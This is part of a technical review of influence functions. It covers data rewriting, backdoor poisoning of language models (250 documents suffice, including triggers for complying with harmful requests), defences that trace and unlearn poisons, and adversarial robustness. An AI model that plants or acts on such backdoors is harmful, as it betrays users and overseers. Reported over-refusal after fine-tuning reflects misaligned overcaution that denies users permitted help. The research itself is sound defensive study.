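| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Adding 1,600 refusals to randomly chosen training examples raised abstention by less than 6 percentage points, as the column for random examples shows. Most of the effect came from choosing the right instructions.

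The influence formula helps explain how an example can be a good place to intervene even when its weight hardly matters. Deleting an example with score $\mathcal I_{\text{old}}$ should change the behaviour by $-\mathcal I_{\text{old}}/n$. Rewriting it moves the same weight to a new version, so the predicted change is

$$\frac{\mathcal I_{\text{new}}-\mathcal I_{\text{old}}}{n}.$$

If the old score is −2 and the new one would be 10, deleting the example gains $2/n$ and rewriting its response gains $12/n$. Replacing a whole response is too large a change for this calculation to predict accurately, and Luo and colleagues use the scores only to choose examples. But when they rescored the examples with responses that abstain, the scores rose sharply, and those of the lowest group changed sign.

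Many of the selected instructions resembled unanswerable questions. One high-scoring example paired a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal. A low-scoring one paired a request to compare two pieces of music with a confident answer. Luo and colleagues also selected examples by how strongly the model's internal activations marked them as unanswerable. Rewriting the responses in those examples as refusals had much less effect, probably because many of them were already refusals. On the smallest model, selecting examples by influence score also worked better than selecting them by TRAK, training loss or plain gradient similarity.

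Deletion may have done so little because the model learned much the same thing from the remaining 62,400 examples. Kowal and colleagues had more success with removal, but they were removing bad examples from fine-tuning sets in which half the examples were bad.

Rewriting also made the models abstain on more questions that they should have answered. For Qwen3.5-2B with the lowest-scoring examples rewritten, the share of abstentions that were justified fell from 75% to 64%. Luo and colleagues call this drop minor, but that seems to understate it. When they repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, the rewritten data made a model refuse more such requests, but its score on a test for excessive refusal worsened from 0.52 to as low as 0.25.

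### 250 poisoned documents

The edits discussed so far try to change a model's responses to ordinary inputs, but many other training examples also affect those responses. A backdoor changes the response to a trigger that may appear nowhere else in the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many documents it takes to implant a backdoor.

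In one study, researchers pretrained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. They added poisoned documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest model's.

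In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples did little to change the number of poisoned examples required.

This shows that a model can learn a behaviour from a tiny part of its training data, and that adding unrelated text does not necessarily dilute it. It does not show that ordinary predictions depend on so few documents. Clean text contains almost no evidence about what should follow the trigger, so it does not counteract the poisoned documents. For ordinary completions, Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread over many passages. Rosser and colleagues tried and failed to replace one animal word with another, which also suggests that a learned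 preference is much harder to change.

Souly and colleagues computed no influence scores, but removing any one of the 250 documents would probably change very little, since 100 documents were too few and 250 were enough. A model's behaviour can depend entirely on a group of examples even when each one has a small leave-one-out effect.

The backdoors in these experiments were also simple. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

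### Tracing an attack to its poisoned examples

A defender who notices a suspicious prediction could rank the training data by influence on it and remove the top examples. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Delta-Influence* that this often fails. They don't fully explain why, but the influence formula suggests two reasons. First, well-fitted examples tend to have low scores, and a successfully poisoned network usually fits its poisons well. Second, clean images can score highly because they share the predicted label or are unusual.

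Li and colleagues therefore look at how the scores change when they alter the test image. They blur, rotate or recolour the image and pair it with a random wrong label, which breaks the connection the attack created between the image and the target label. If a high score means support for the label, the scores of the poisoned training images then drop sharply, which Li and colleagues call influence collapse. (The formula in their paper has the opposite sign, so by that formula the scores should rise.) The scores of most clean images change much less, or in no consistent direction.

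A single transformation also lowers the scores of some clean images. To avoid removing too many of them, Li and colleagues use several transformations and flag a training image only if its score falls far enough under nearly all of them. They then retrain without the flagged images. The method requires no knowledge of the attack, but it requires at least one test image affected by it.

They tested the method against three attacks on a ResNet18 network. One adds a visible patch to the corner of an image, one spreads an invisible pattern across it, and the third is Geiping and colleagues' *Witches' Brew*. The table compares the method with ordinary EK-FAC scores. "Found" is the share of poisoned images that each method flagged, and "precision" is the share of flagged images that were poisoned.

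| Dataset and attack | EK-FAC: found | EK-FAC: precision | Delta-Influence: found | Delta-Influence: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, invisible pattern | 100% | 2.9% | 100% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR-10, *Witches' Brew* | 17.4% | 0.8% | 19.4% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10, corner patch | 67.1% | 2.8% | 99.1% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-100, invisible pattern | 96.8% | 0.9% | 100% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-100, *Witches' Brew* | 47.2% | 0.4% | 62.4% | 2.1% |
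| CIFAR-100, corner patch | 70.0% | 3.2% | 96.9% | 37.3% |

After retraining, the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in all six cases with Delta-Influence, but in only three with EK-FAC. Most of the images Delta-Influence flagged were clean, however. In the first row, it flagged about 3,800 of the 50,000 training images to catch 500 poisons. EK-FAC flagged about 17,000, a third of the dataset, to catch the same 500. Retraining without a few thousand clean images reduced accuracy only slightly here, but removing them would matter more if the data were scarce.

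The scores were worst at identifying the poisons of *Witches' Brew*. On CIFAR-10, removing the images that Delta-Influence flagged ended the attack, although they included only 19% of the poisons. Removing only the other 81% left the attack working every time. Li and colleagues conclude that only a few of the poisons matter in this attack. The comparison is not quite fair, because the flagged set also contained roughly 2,800 clean images and the other set contained none. Even so, about 400 of the 500 poisons were unnecessary. To stop the attack with the invisible pattern, by contrast, a defender has to remove nearly all of its poisons.

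When Li and colleagues traced influence on a known poisoned training image instead of an affected test image, they found only 8% of the *Witches' Brew* poisons on CIFAR-10, and the attack still worked. On a dataset of larger images with the corner patch, precision rose from 49% with one affected test image to 67% with five.

### Filtering fine-tuning data by influence

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, use influence scores to find tampered training data without needing a suspicious prediction to start from. They study models fine-tuned to summarize documents, where an attacker has altered some of the example summaries to reverse their sentiment, add toxic language, change a fact or introduce a demographic bias. They rank the training examples by the absolute size of their influence on 1,000 clean documents, then run automatic checks on the top 20% for signs of tampering,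 such as a negative summary of a positive article. Finally, they briefly train the model to raise its loss on the flagged examples, so that it unlearns them.

In this setting, poisons did have large scores. With 10% of the data poisoned, between 71% and 86% of the altered summaries ranked in the top 20%, depending on the model and the attack. Thota and Nilizadeh report that the full procedure found 84% to 94% of the poisons. It could not have found that many by examining only the top 20%, so these are presumably percentages of the poisons that reached the inspection stage. If so, the procedure found about 60% to 80% of all the poisons.

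Unlearning removed about 85% of the unwanted behaviour on average and barely affected summary quality. Retraining without the poisoned examples removed all of it and took 18 minutes, compared with 14 for unlearning. Unlearning saved more time on the bigger language models, which take hours to retrain.

An attacker who knows about the filter can partly evade it. When Thota and Nilizadeh spread the poisons evenly over high, medium and low influence, the procedure found 74% of them, down from 90%. Even 74% is hard to reconcile with a filter that discards everything outside the top 20%.

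The filter works better than ordinary scores did against the image attacks, partly because its task is easier. The attackers control 5% to 20% of the data, and the altered summaries affect the model's behaviour on all documents, including the clean ones used for scoring. A backdoor has no visible effect on clean documents, so the poisoned examples that create it could have little influence on the model's behaviour on those documents. This filter would probably miss the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used.

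Thota and Nilizadeh also found that models trained on poisoned data were more sensitive to changes in their input. They made small changes, such as misspellings and synonyms, to the opening sentences of a document and measured how much more often the summary left those sentences out. The relative increase averaged 3.0 for clean models and at least 8.2 for models with 10% or more of their training data poisoned. A threshold between those values separated the two groups without error, and the test doesn't require access to the training data.

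## Training examples that make a network easier to fool

Thota and Nilizadeh's poisoned models reacted more strongly than clean ones to small input changes. Ordinary training data may also contain examples that make a network easier to fool. Some researchers blame particular examples, mainly mislabelled or unusual ones that a network can fit only by memorising them. Others argue that the weakness comes from patterns throughout the data, in which case removing individual examples would do little to reduce it.

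Most of the studies report both ordinary accuracy and robust accuracy. Ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an attacker has changed each image, within a set limit, to mislead it. The most widely used defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns to correctly label adversarial examples (images altered in this way) that are generated during training.

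### Measuring memorisation

Self-influence estimates how much a model's fit to an example depends on training on it. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured this by actually retraining. Their memorisation score for an example $(x_i,y_i)$ in a training set $S$ is

$$\Pr[h(x_i)=y_i \text{ after training on } S]\;-\;\Pr[h(x_i)=y_i \text{ after training on } S \text{ without } i],$$

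where $h$ is the trained network and the probabilities cover the randomness of training. A score near 1 means that the network labels the example correctly only if it has trained on it.

Computing the score directly for 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data, so every run provides information about every example. They trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Suppose 1,400 of the 2,000 ImageNet networks trained on a certain photograph. If 1,330 of those (95%) label it correctly and 120 of the other 600 (20%) do, the score is $0.95-0.20=0.75$.

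Images with scores near 0 were typical of their class, while those with scores near 1 were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled. About 32% of ImageNet's training images scored 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6, so memorisation is useful overall.

Feldman and Zhang attribute this to the many rare kinds of image in such datasets. A network that memorises the only training photograph of an unusual type of bobsled can recognise a similar one in the test set. They found that accuracy on 1,462 ImageNet test images depended substantially on at least one memorised training image of the same class, and for 1,298 of these it depended on only one. During training, a rare but correctly labelled image looks much like a mislabelled one, so a network that memorises rare images will also memorise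 mislabelled ones.

Most of the memorisation happens before the last layer. When Feldman and Zhang kept the earlier layers of a fully trained CIFAR-100 network fixed and retrained only the last one, they found 38 training images with scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. Influence scores calculated for the last layer alone would therefore probably miss most of the memorisation in a deep network.

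### Fitting wrong labels

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) argue in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that memorising wrong labels damages a network's robustness, which Feldman and Zhang did not measure. "Benign overfitting" refers to the finding that networks can fit mislabelled training data perfectly and still do well on ordinary test data.

The argument is geometric. Suppose the images fall into $k$ equally common clusters of radius $\rho$, each containing a single class, and each training label is wrong with probability $\eta$. Once the training set has at least

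$$\frac{k}{\eta}\log\frac{k}{\delta}$$

examples, every cluster contains a mislabelled one with probability at least $1-\delta$. Any two points in a cluster are at most $2\rho$ apart. If the network fits all its training labels, an attacker who can move an image by $2\rho$ can therefore make it misclassify any test image, by moving that image onto a mislabelled training example. With 100 clusters, 1% wrong labels and $\delta=0.05$, about 76,000 training examples are enough. The network's ordinary accuracy can still be almost perfect, because it may be wrong only at the mislabelled points themselves.

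This result is worrying only if $2\rho$ is a small change to an image. Sanyal and colleagues also acknowledge that real networks are much more vulnerable than memorised label noise alone would make them.

They tested the argument on an artificial dataset made from just two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1. Each of the 4,000 training examples was one of these images plus random noise, and they flipped some of the labels. When the image noise was weak, the network could not tell the copies apart well enough to memorise the wrong labels, and it stayed robust. When the image noise was strong, the network fitted every label, and over a range of label-flipping rates, test error stayed close to zero while adversarial error jumped. Most of the adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples in the network's internal representation. There were far fewer adversarial examples early in training,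 before the network had fitted the wrong labels. On the full MNIST dataset, adversarial error also rose much faster than ordinary error as the share of random labels grew.

Adversarial training seems to prevent some of this memorisation. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's training images. An ordinary network fitted all of these labels, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit the labels of 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. But about 9,000 images had random labels, and only about a tenth of those labels would be right by chance, so the adversarially trained network still fitted most of the wrong labels.

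On CIFAR-10, Sanyal and colleagues found that the training images an adversarially trained network got wrong had higher memorisation scores than average. Some were mislabelled in the original dataset, but others were rare images with correct labels. For some of the test images the network got wrong, they found a very similar training image that it had also got wrong. This helps explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. Their test accuracy fell from 95.25% to 92.77% with a weak attack during training and to 81.62% with a stronger one.

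Later work makes the link between label noise and weakness to attack less direct. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves a stronger version of the theorem, but its experiments suggest that human labelling mistakes do less harm than random ones. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove that an adversarially trained linear classifier can fit noisy data and still have nearly optimal adversarial error if the attack is moderate. Both theorems can hold because fitting a wrong label does harm only if the attacker can move inputs into the region it affects.

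### Removing difficult examples

If unusual examples make a network easier to fool, removing them should make it more robust. *Less is More* (Liu, Chen and Chen, 2018) was an early test of this, motivated partly by Koh and Liang's finding that ambiguous images have a lot of influence. One method trained a network on digits from 340 computer fonts and discarded the handwritten MNIST digits that it could not label confidently. The other discarded the images on which a network trained on the full dataset was least confident.

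The strictest version of the first method removed about half of the 60,000 training images, and the strictest version of the second removed 59%. After a five-step attack, the resulting networks labelled 82.8% and more than 92.6% of the images correctly, respectively, and ordinary accuracy stayed above 95%. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, removing 6% of the images lowered ordinary accuracy from 94.26% to 92.74%. Attackers also had to make larger changes to fool the networks trained on the reduced datasets.

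But these networks were not robust to stronger attacks. Liu, Chen and Chen also built a detector that flags an image if the original network and the one trained on the reduced dataset disagree too much about it. When they increased the attack from five steps to 15, the second network correctly labelled only 1.7% of the adversarial images that the detector had missed. They did not test attackers who know about the detector, leaving that to future work. They also did not compare the results with removing the same number of random images, which matters when a method discards half the data.

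Adversarial training offers a better test because it produces networks with some real robustness. But partway through training, robust accuracy on test images starts to fall while accuracy on training images keeps rising, which researchers call robust overfitting. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) traced this to difficult examples.

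In one study, researchers ranked training images by difficulty, using the average loss on each image's adversarial versions over the whole of training. They divided CIFAR-10's training set into ten groups by difficulty and tracked each group's loss. Early in training, the network mostly learned the easy groups. Later, the loss on the hardest groups fell fastest while the robust error on test images rose.

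The timing alone doesn't prove that the hard images caused the decline, so Liu, Huang and colleagues also trained networks on only 10,000 images each. Robust accuracy on the test set did not decline during training with the easiest 10,000 images, but it did with a random 10,000. Adversarial training failed almost completely with the hardest 10,000. The hard images varied much more than the easy ones, and some were ambiguous or mislabelled. But adding harder images to the training set still improved the network if training stopped early enough.

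Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, measured what happens when the hard images are left out of an otherwise complete training set. They pruned a fifth of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and used adversarial training:

| Training images | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
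| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Leaving the hardest images out of training raised robust accuracy by 1.6 percentage points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.5 points. The gain started to shrink after leaving out more than about 20% of the data, and it was smaller when training used weaker attacks.

They also checked whether the network had merely memorised the hard images. A network trained on the full dataset could correctly label up to 100% of the 5,000 hardest images under attack, while one trained without them got 0%. Networks did well on the 5,000 easiest images even without training on them. This comparison resembles a memorisation score, calculated for a whole group of images under attack. The 0% result is partly due to selection, though, since the researchers chose the hardest images because networks kept getting them wrong.

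Another experiment by Lee and colleagues casts doubt on the idea that wrong labels are the main problem. When they randomized the labels of the 5,000 hardest images, ordinary accuracy fell but robust accuracy hardly changed. Robust accuracy did fall when they randomized the labels of the 5,000 easiest images. An adversarially trained network may already learn so little of general use from its hardest images that their labels barely affect its robustness.

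### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that images contain many faint patterns that do predict the label, although people cannot see or make sense of them. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, so an attacker can change the prediction by altering the faint ones.

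They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]>0.$$

It is robust if it still agrees on average after an attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\right]>0.$$

A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust. In the earlier linear model with 10,000 small weights, the total would be such a feature if its sign usually matched the label, because tiny changes to all the pixels can reverse that sign.

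In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone. They chose a target class for each training image, such as "cat" for a photo of a dog. They changed the image slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". Nearly every image in the resulting training set looked mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

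In one version they picked the target class at random for each image, so visible features such as ears and fur had almost no connection with the new label. In the other, every image of a class got the same target, so that all dogs became "cat", for instance. A network that learned from visible features would then call real dogs cats. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
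|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed class for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. From changes that people can hardly see, the new network had learned enough to classify real photographs, even when everything visible in its training images pointed to the wrong answer. If adversarial changes only exploited accidental features of one network, such as traces of a few memorised images, another network should not have learned anything about new photographs from them.

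Ilyas and colleagues also removed non-robust features from a training set. For each image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network represented the two in nearly the same way. The adjusted image kept the features that network used, but any others came from the unrelated image and so did not predict the label. A network trained normally on these images had good accuracy both with and without an attack. When they repeated the procedure using an ordinary network instead of the adversarially trained one, the resulting network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

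Non-robust features would also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the types that had learned most from these images.

### Objections to the features explanation

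The main objection is that some adversarial examples are bugs. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial changes that do not transfer to other networks, and found that a new network could not learn to classify ordinary images from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but reply that non-robust features need not be the only cause, because a network that uses them will be vulnerable whatever other weaknesses it has. They add that Nakkiran's result supports their account of transfer, since the changes that failed to transfer also contained nothing useful to learn. The reply is reasonable, but its claim is weaker than the one in the paper's title. The relabelling experiment shows that useful non-robust features exist and that networks can learn from them, but it doesn't measure how much of a network's vulnerability they cause.

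Gabriel Goh raised the narrower concern that changing an image so that a network classifies it as a cat could also add a faint trace of a robust cat feature, which the new network might learn from. He found that this leakage could account for a small part of the accuracy in the version with random targets. It is less likely to explain the accuracy in the version with fixed targets, because the robust features there mostly point to the wrong class.

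Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, give another interpretation of the same experiment. Superposition means a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features must share directions and interfere with each other. The interference is normally small because few features are active at once. An attacker can activate many features slightly, so their small effects on another feature add up. Under this interpretation, the altered images in the relabelling experiment would contain mixtures of features that the first network uses, and a second network could learn from those mixtures.

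Gorton and Lewis tested this on a small model that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. As they increased superposition, the model generally became easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not control superposition in a real image network, so the evidence there is indirect. In a ResNet18, a strong attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as measured by a separate model trained to detect them. Adversarially trained versions also seemed to have less superposition. Gorton and Lewis accept that there may be other causes.

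On this account, the network is easy to fool partly because of how it stores what it has learned. Removing training examples would help only if it left the network with fewer features to store.

### What removing examples can achieve

The two explanations are compatible if neither is taken as complete. Lee and colleagues combine them in a simple model. In it, a normal image has one robust feature and many weak non-robust ones, while a hard image has no robust feature. Adversarial training stops the network from using the non-robust features, so it can fit a hard image only by memorising something particular to that image.

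Their experiments partly support this. Ordinary training on only the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images gave a test accuracy of 77.6%, almost the same as the 78.5% from the 10,000 easiest, so the hard images contain plenty of information about their classes. But adversarial training on the hard images gave a robust accuracy of only 8.7%, below the 10% expected from guessing, compared with 39.6% for the easy ones. What the network learned from the hard images in ordinary training was apparently of little use under attack. If so, some training examples are worse than others because of the kind of features a network learns from them.

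The size of the effects suggests that particular training examples account for the smaller part of the problem. In the pruning experiment, the gap between ordinary and robust accuracy was 35.4 percentage points with all the images and 31.3 without the hardest fifth. More than half of that reduction came from lower ordinary accuracy. Under attack, the network still misclassified almost 47% of test images, including those it got wrong without the attack. If the damage came mainly from the hard images, removing them should have reduced it much more.

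If non-robust features are spread across nearly all images, removing selected examples will not eliminate them. The alternatives are to change every image, as Ilyas and colleagues did, or to change the training objective, as adversarial training does. Adding data may not help much either. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that robustness rises only with the logarithm of the amount of training data, so each tenfold increase brings roughly the same gain. It also reports that careful data selection and model size mattered more than the training method.

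Removal can also reduce accuracy on rare types of image, even when average accuracy barely changes, because some memorised images are the network's only examples of those types. Feldman and Zhang warn that methods which limit memorisation will do the most harm to groups that are poorly represented in the data. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), memorising correctly labelled but unusual examples improves ordinary accuracy and has little effect on robustness, while memorising wrong labels reduces robustness. It would therefore be better to remove only the mislabelled images, but difficulty alone does not distinguish them from the unusual ones.

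Reducing the influence of hard examples on training is gentler than removing them. Lee and colleagues used label smoothing, which replaces a label of 100% "dog" with about 90% "dog" and spreads the rest over the other classes, so the network is less likely to memorise the image. Smoothing only the hardest images' labels raised robust accuracy about as much as removing those images did, and reduced ordinary accuracy less. They then proposed making the smoothing proportional to each image's difficulty, which avoids the need to choose a cut-off.

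### Influence on adversarial loss

The examples in all these experiments were chosen by difficulty or memorisation, which are indirect signs that an example harms robustness. An influence function can estimate the harm directly if we replace the test example in the influence score with an adversarial version, $\tilde z_{\text{test}}$. Removing a training example with a positive score should then make the model more robust.

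*Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes a measure of this kind for linear models, with the sign reversed because it gives the effect of removal. It can also be used to reweight examples instead of deleting them. If the model's output for a test input $x$ is $s=\theta^\top x+b$, the adversarial version is

$$\tilde x = x-\gamma\,\frac{s}{\theta^\top\theta}\,\theta, \qquad \gamma>1.$$

With $\gamma=1$ this would be the shortest move that reaches the boundary between the classes, and a larger $\gamma$ moves the input across it. The output changes from $s$ to $(1-\gamma)s$, so with $\gamma=1.1$ an output of 2 becomes $-0.2$.

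This attack has no size limit, so it can always push an input across the decision boundary. If someone retrained the model without a harmful training example and repeated the attack on the new model, it would succeed just as often. The score holds the altered inputs fixed, so it estimates only how well the new model would resist attacks designed for the old one.

Limiting the size of the change to the test example avoids this problem. Suppose $\tilde z_{\text{test}}$ is the worst version of the test example within the limit, meaning the one with the highest loss. A slight change in the parameters will usually move the worst version a little, but that movement has no first-order effect on the loss because the loss was already at its maximum. The influence score therefore gives the correct rate of change even if the attacker adapts. For an adversarially trained network, the training gradient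 and the Hessian must also use the adversarial loss.

The estimates would still have the errors that influence functions have in deep networks, and retraining could check them only for large groups of examples. Removing 10,000 hard images raised robust accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. That averages less than 0.0002 points per image, which is far too little to detect by removing one image at a time.

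## Shu and Zhu's influence measure for images, layers and pixels

The influence scores discussed so far estimate the effect of changing a network's training data. Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, instead use "influence" to mean how sensitive a trained network's predictions are to small changes in the input or the network's weights. Their FI ("first-order influence") measure works for a whole image, a single pixel, a whole network or one of its layers. They use it to find unusual images, compare networks and choose pixels to attack. For whole images and whole networks, however, it depends only on how confident the network is.

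### Why gradients are hard to compare

The obvious way to measure sensitivity is by the size of a gradient. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) uses the Jacobian norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives of every class probability with respect to every pixel. If someone adds a little random noise to every pixel, the average squared change in the class probabilities is the noise variance times the square of this norm.

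They trained thousands of simple networks on four image datasets and compared the norm, averaged over test images, with the gap between training and test performance. Networks with lower norms usually had smaller gaps. Training on random labels raised the norm, and adding shifted copies of the training images lowered it.

The norm was less reliable for individual images. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones. With two classes, this can happen because the derivative of a class probability $p$ contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is close to zero whenever the network is confident, whether it is right or wrong.

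A gradient's size also depends on units. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, every derivative with respect to brightness becomes 255 times smaller, though the network and the images are the same. Researchers can agree on a scale for pixels, but Shu and Zhu point out that this is harder for weights. The weights of a convolutional layer have no natural scale in common with the parameters of a batch normalization layer, which standardizes and rescales the signals passing through a network. A larger gradient in one of these layers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the layer is more fragile.

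Statisticians had met a similar problem with Cook's local influence. Zhu, Ibrahim and colleagues (2007) note in *Perturbation selection and influence measures in local influence analysis* that multiplying the quantity of interest by a constant can change the conclusions drawn from Cook's curvature. They also warn that some perturbations have a large effect only because they are large. In a genetic study, for example, perturbing a big family will probably change the results more than perturbing a small one. They therefore measured the size of a perturbation by how much it changes the model's probability distribution. Shu and Zhu adapted this idea to classifiers with many inputs and few classes.

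### From class probabilities to a score

Suppose a network gives $K$ classes the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$, and a small perturbation changes each one by $dp_k$. The Fisher metric defines the squared distance between the old and new probabilities as

$$ds^2=\sum_{k=1}^K \frac{dp_k^2}{p_k}.$$

Dividing by $p_k$ gives changes to small probabilities more weight. Moving a probability from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 50 times as much to the squared distance as moving one from 0.50 to 0.51.

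The next step is to choose an objective $f$, usually the negative log probability of the true or predicted label. FI is the largest squared change in $f$ per unit of squared distance, over all directions that the perturbation can take, as the size of the perturbation shrinks to zero:

$$\mathrm{FI}=\max\frac{(df)^2}{ds^2}.$$

For example, suppose there are two classes with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a perturbation moves 0.01 from the first to the second. The negative log probability of the first class rises by about $0.01/0.8=0.0125$. The squared distance is $0.0001/0.8+0.0001/0.2=0.000625$. The FI is therefore $0.0125^2/0.000625=0.25$.

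To find the maximum without trying every direction, let $g_k$ be the gradient of $\log p_k$ with respect to the perturbed quantities, written as a column, and define

$$G=\sum_{k=1}^K p_k\,g_k g_k^\top.$$

A small perturbation $h$ then covers a squared distance of $h^\top G h$. With $\nabla f$ written as a row, the maximum is

$$\mathrm{FI}=\nabla f\;G^{+}\,\nabla f^\top.$$

$G^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $G$, which inverts the matrix only in the directions where it is not zero. $G$ has no ordinary inverse here because it is a sum of only ten terms, one per class, but has 3,072 rows and columns, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 image (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). Most directions in pixel space therefore have no first-order effect on the class probabilities.

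Shu and Zhu use this to keep the calculation small. They place the ten columns $\sqrt{p_k}\,g_k$ side by side in a matrix $L$, so that $G=LL^\top$, and decompose $L$ instead of $G$. The decomposition gives at most ten new coordinates, in which $G$ is the identity matrix. In these coordinates, a small step of a given length covers the same Fisher distance in every direction, and FI is the squared length of the gradient of $f$. The calculation takes roughly one gradient per class and no search.

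FI does not depend on the units of the pixel values. If we multiply every pixel value by a constant $c$, the gradient of $f$ shrinks by a factor of $c$, and so do the gradients $g_k$. Since $G$ contains products of two such gradients, it shrinks by $c^2$ and its pseudoinverse grows by $c^2$, which cancels the two factors of $c$ from $\nabla f$. The Jacobian norm has no term that cancels the factor, so it changes, and so does Cook's measure. Shu and Zhu prove that FI stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates, because $df$ and $ds$ both describe changes in the network's output, which don't depend on how the perturbation is written.

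### A ceiling set by confidence

The following derivation is not in Shu and Zhu's paper. Let $f=-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the chosen class, and suppose a perturbation lowers $p$ by a small amount $d$. Then $f$ rises by $d/p$. The lost probability has to go to the other classes, and the squared distance is smallest if each of them gains in proportion to the probability it already has. In that case they contribute $d^2/(1-p)$, and the chosen class contributes $d^2/p$, so

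$$ds^2\;\ge\;\frac{d^2}{p}+\frac{d^2}{1-p}=\frac{d^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

Dividing $(d/p)^2$ by this gives

$$\mathrm{FI}\;\le\;\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

FI equals this ceiling whenever some perturbation spreads the lost probability in the right proportions. One exists if the available perturbations can move the class probabilities in every direction. The ten class probabilities for a CIFAR-10 image add up to 1, so they can move in only nine independent directions, and changing the image's 3,072 values can normally move them in all nine. When the weights are perturbed instead, the last layer's biases are enough, since each one raises or lowers the raw output for one class.

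For a whole image or a whole network, then, FI is $(1-p)/p$, which can be calculated from $p$ without a gradient. This equals $e^{L}-1$, where $L$ is the loss $-\log p$, so ranking images by FI is the same as ranking them by loss. Among DenseNet121's predictions for CIFAR-10 test images, the highest FI was 2.22, for a dog classified as a bird. The formula gives a probability of $1/(1+2.22)$, or about 0.31, for "bird". On MNIST the highest FI was 1.28, for a 1 classified as a 7, which means a probability of about 0.44 for "7".

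The ceiling follows from the invariance that Shu and Zhu present as the measure's main advantage. An adversarial example changes pixel brightness only slightly, but a measure that is the same in all units cannot include how much the pixels have to change. Two networks with the same confidence in a label get the same score, even if an invisible change flips one network's prediction and only a drastic change flips the other's.

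Conversely, FI can fall without the network becoming any harder to fool. If a network gives two classes the probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, doubling its raw outputs (the numbers it converts into probabilities) changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers FI from 0.33 to 0.11. But doubling doesn't change which output is larger for any input, so the same perturbations change the label as before.

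In FI, the matrix $G$ and the gradient come from the same single image, and they largely cancel. Self-influence has a similar formula but avoids this cancellation because its Hessian comes from the whole training set.

### Finding unusual images

Shu and Zhu tested the measure on ResNet50 and DenseNet121, trained on CIFAR-10 and MNIST without data augmentation. ResNet50 classified 88.70% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and DenseNet121 classified 91.16% correctly. Both exceeded 99% accuracy on MNIST.

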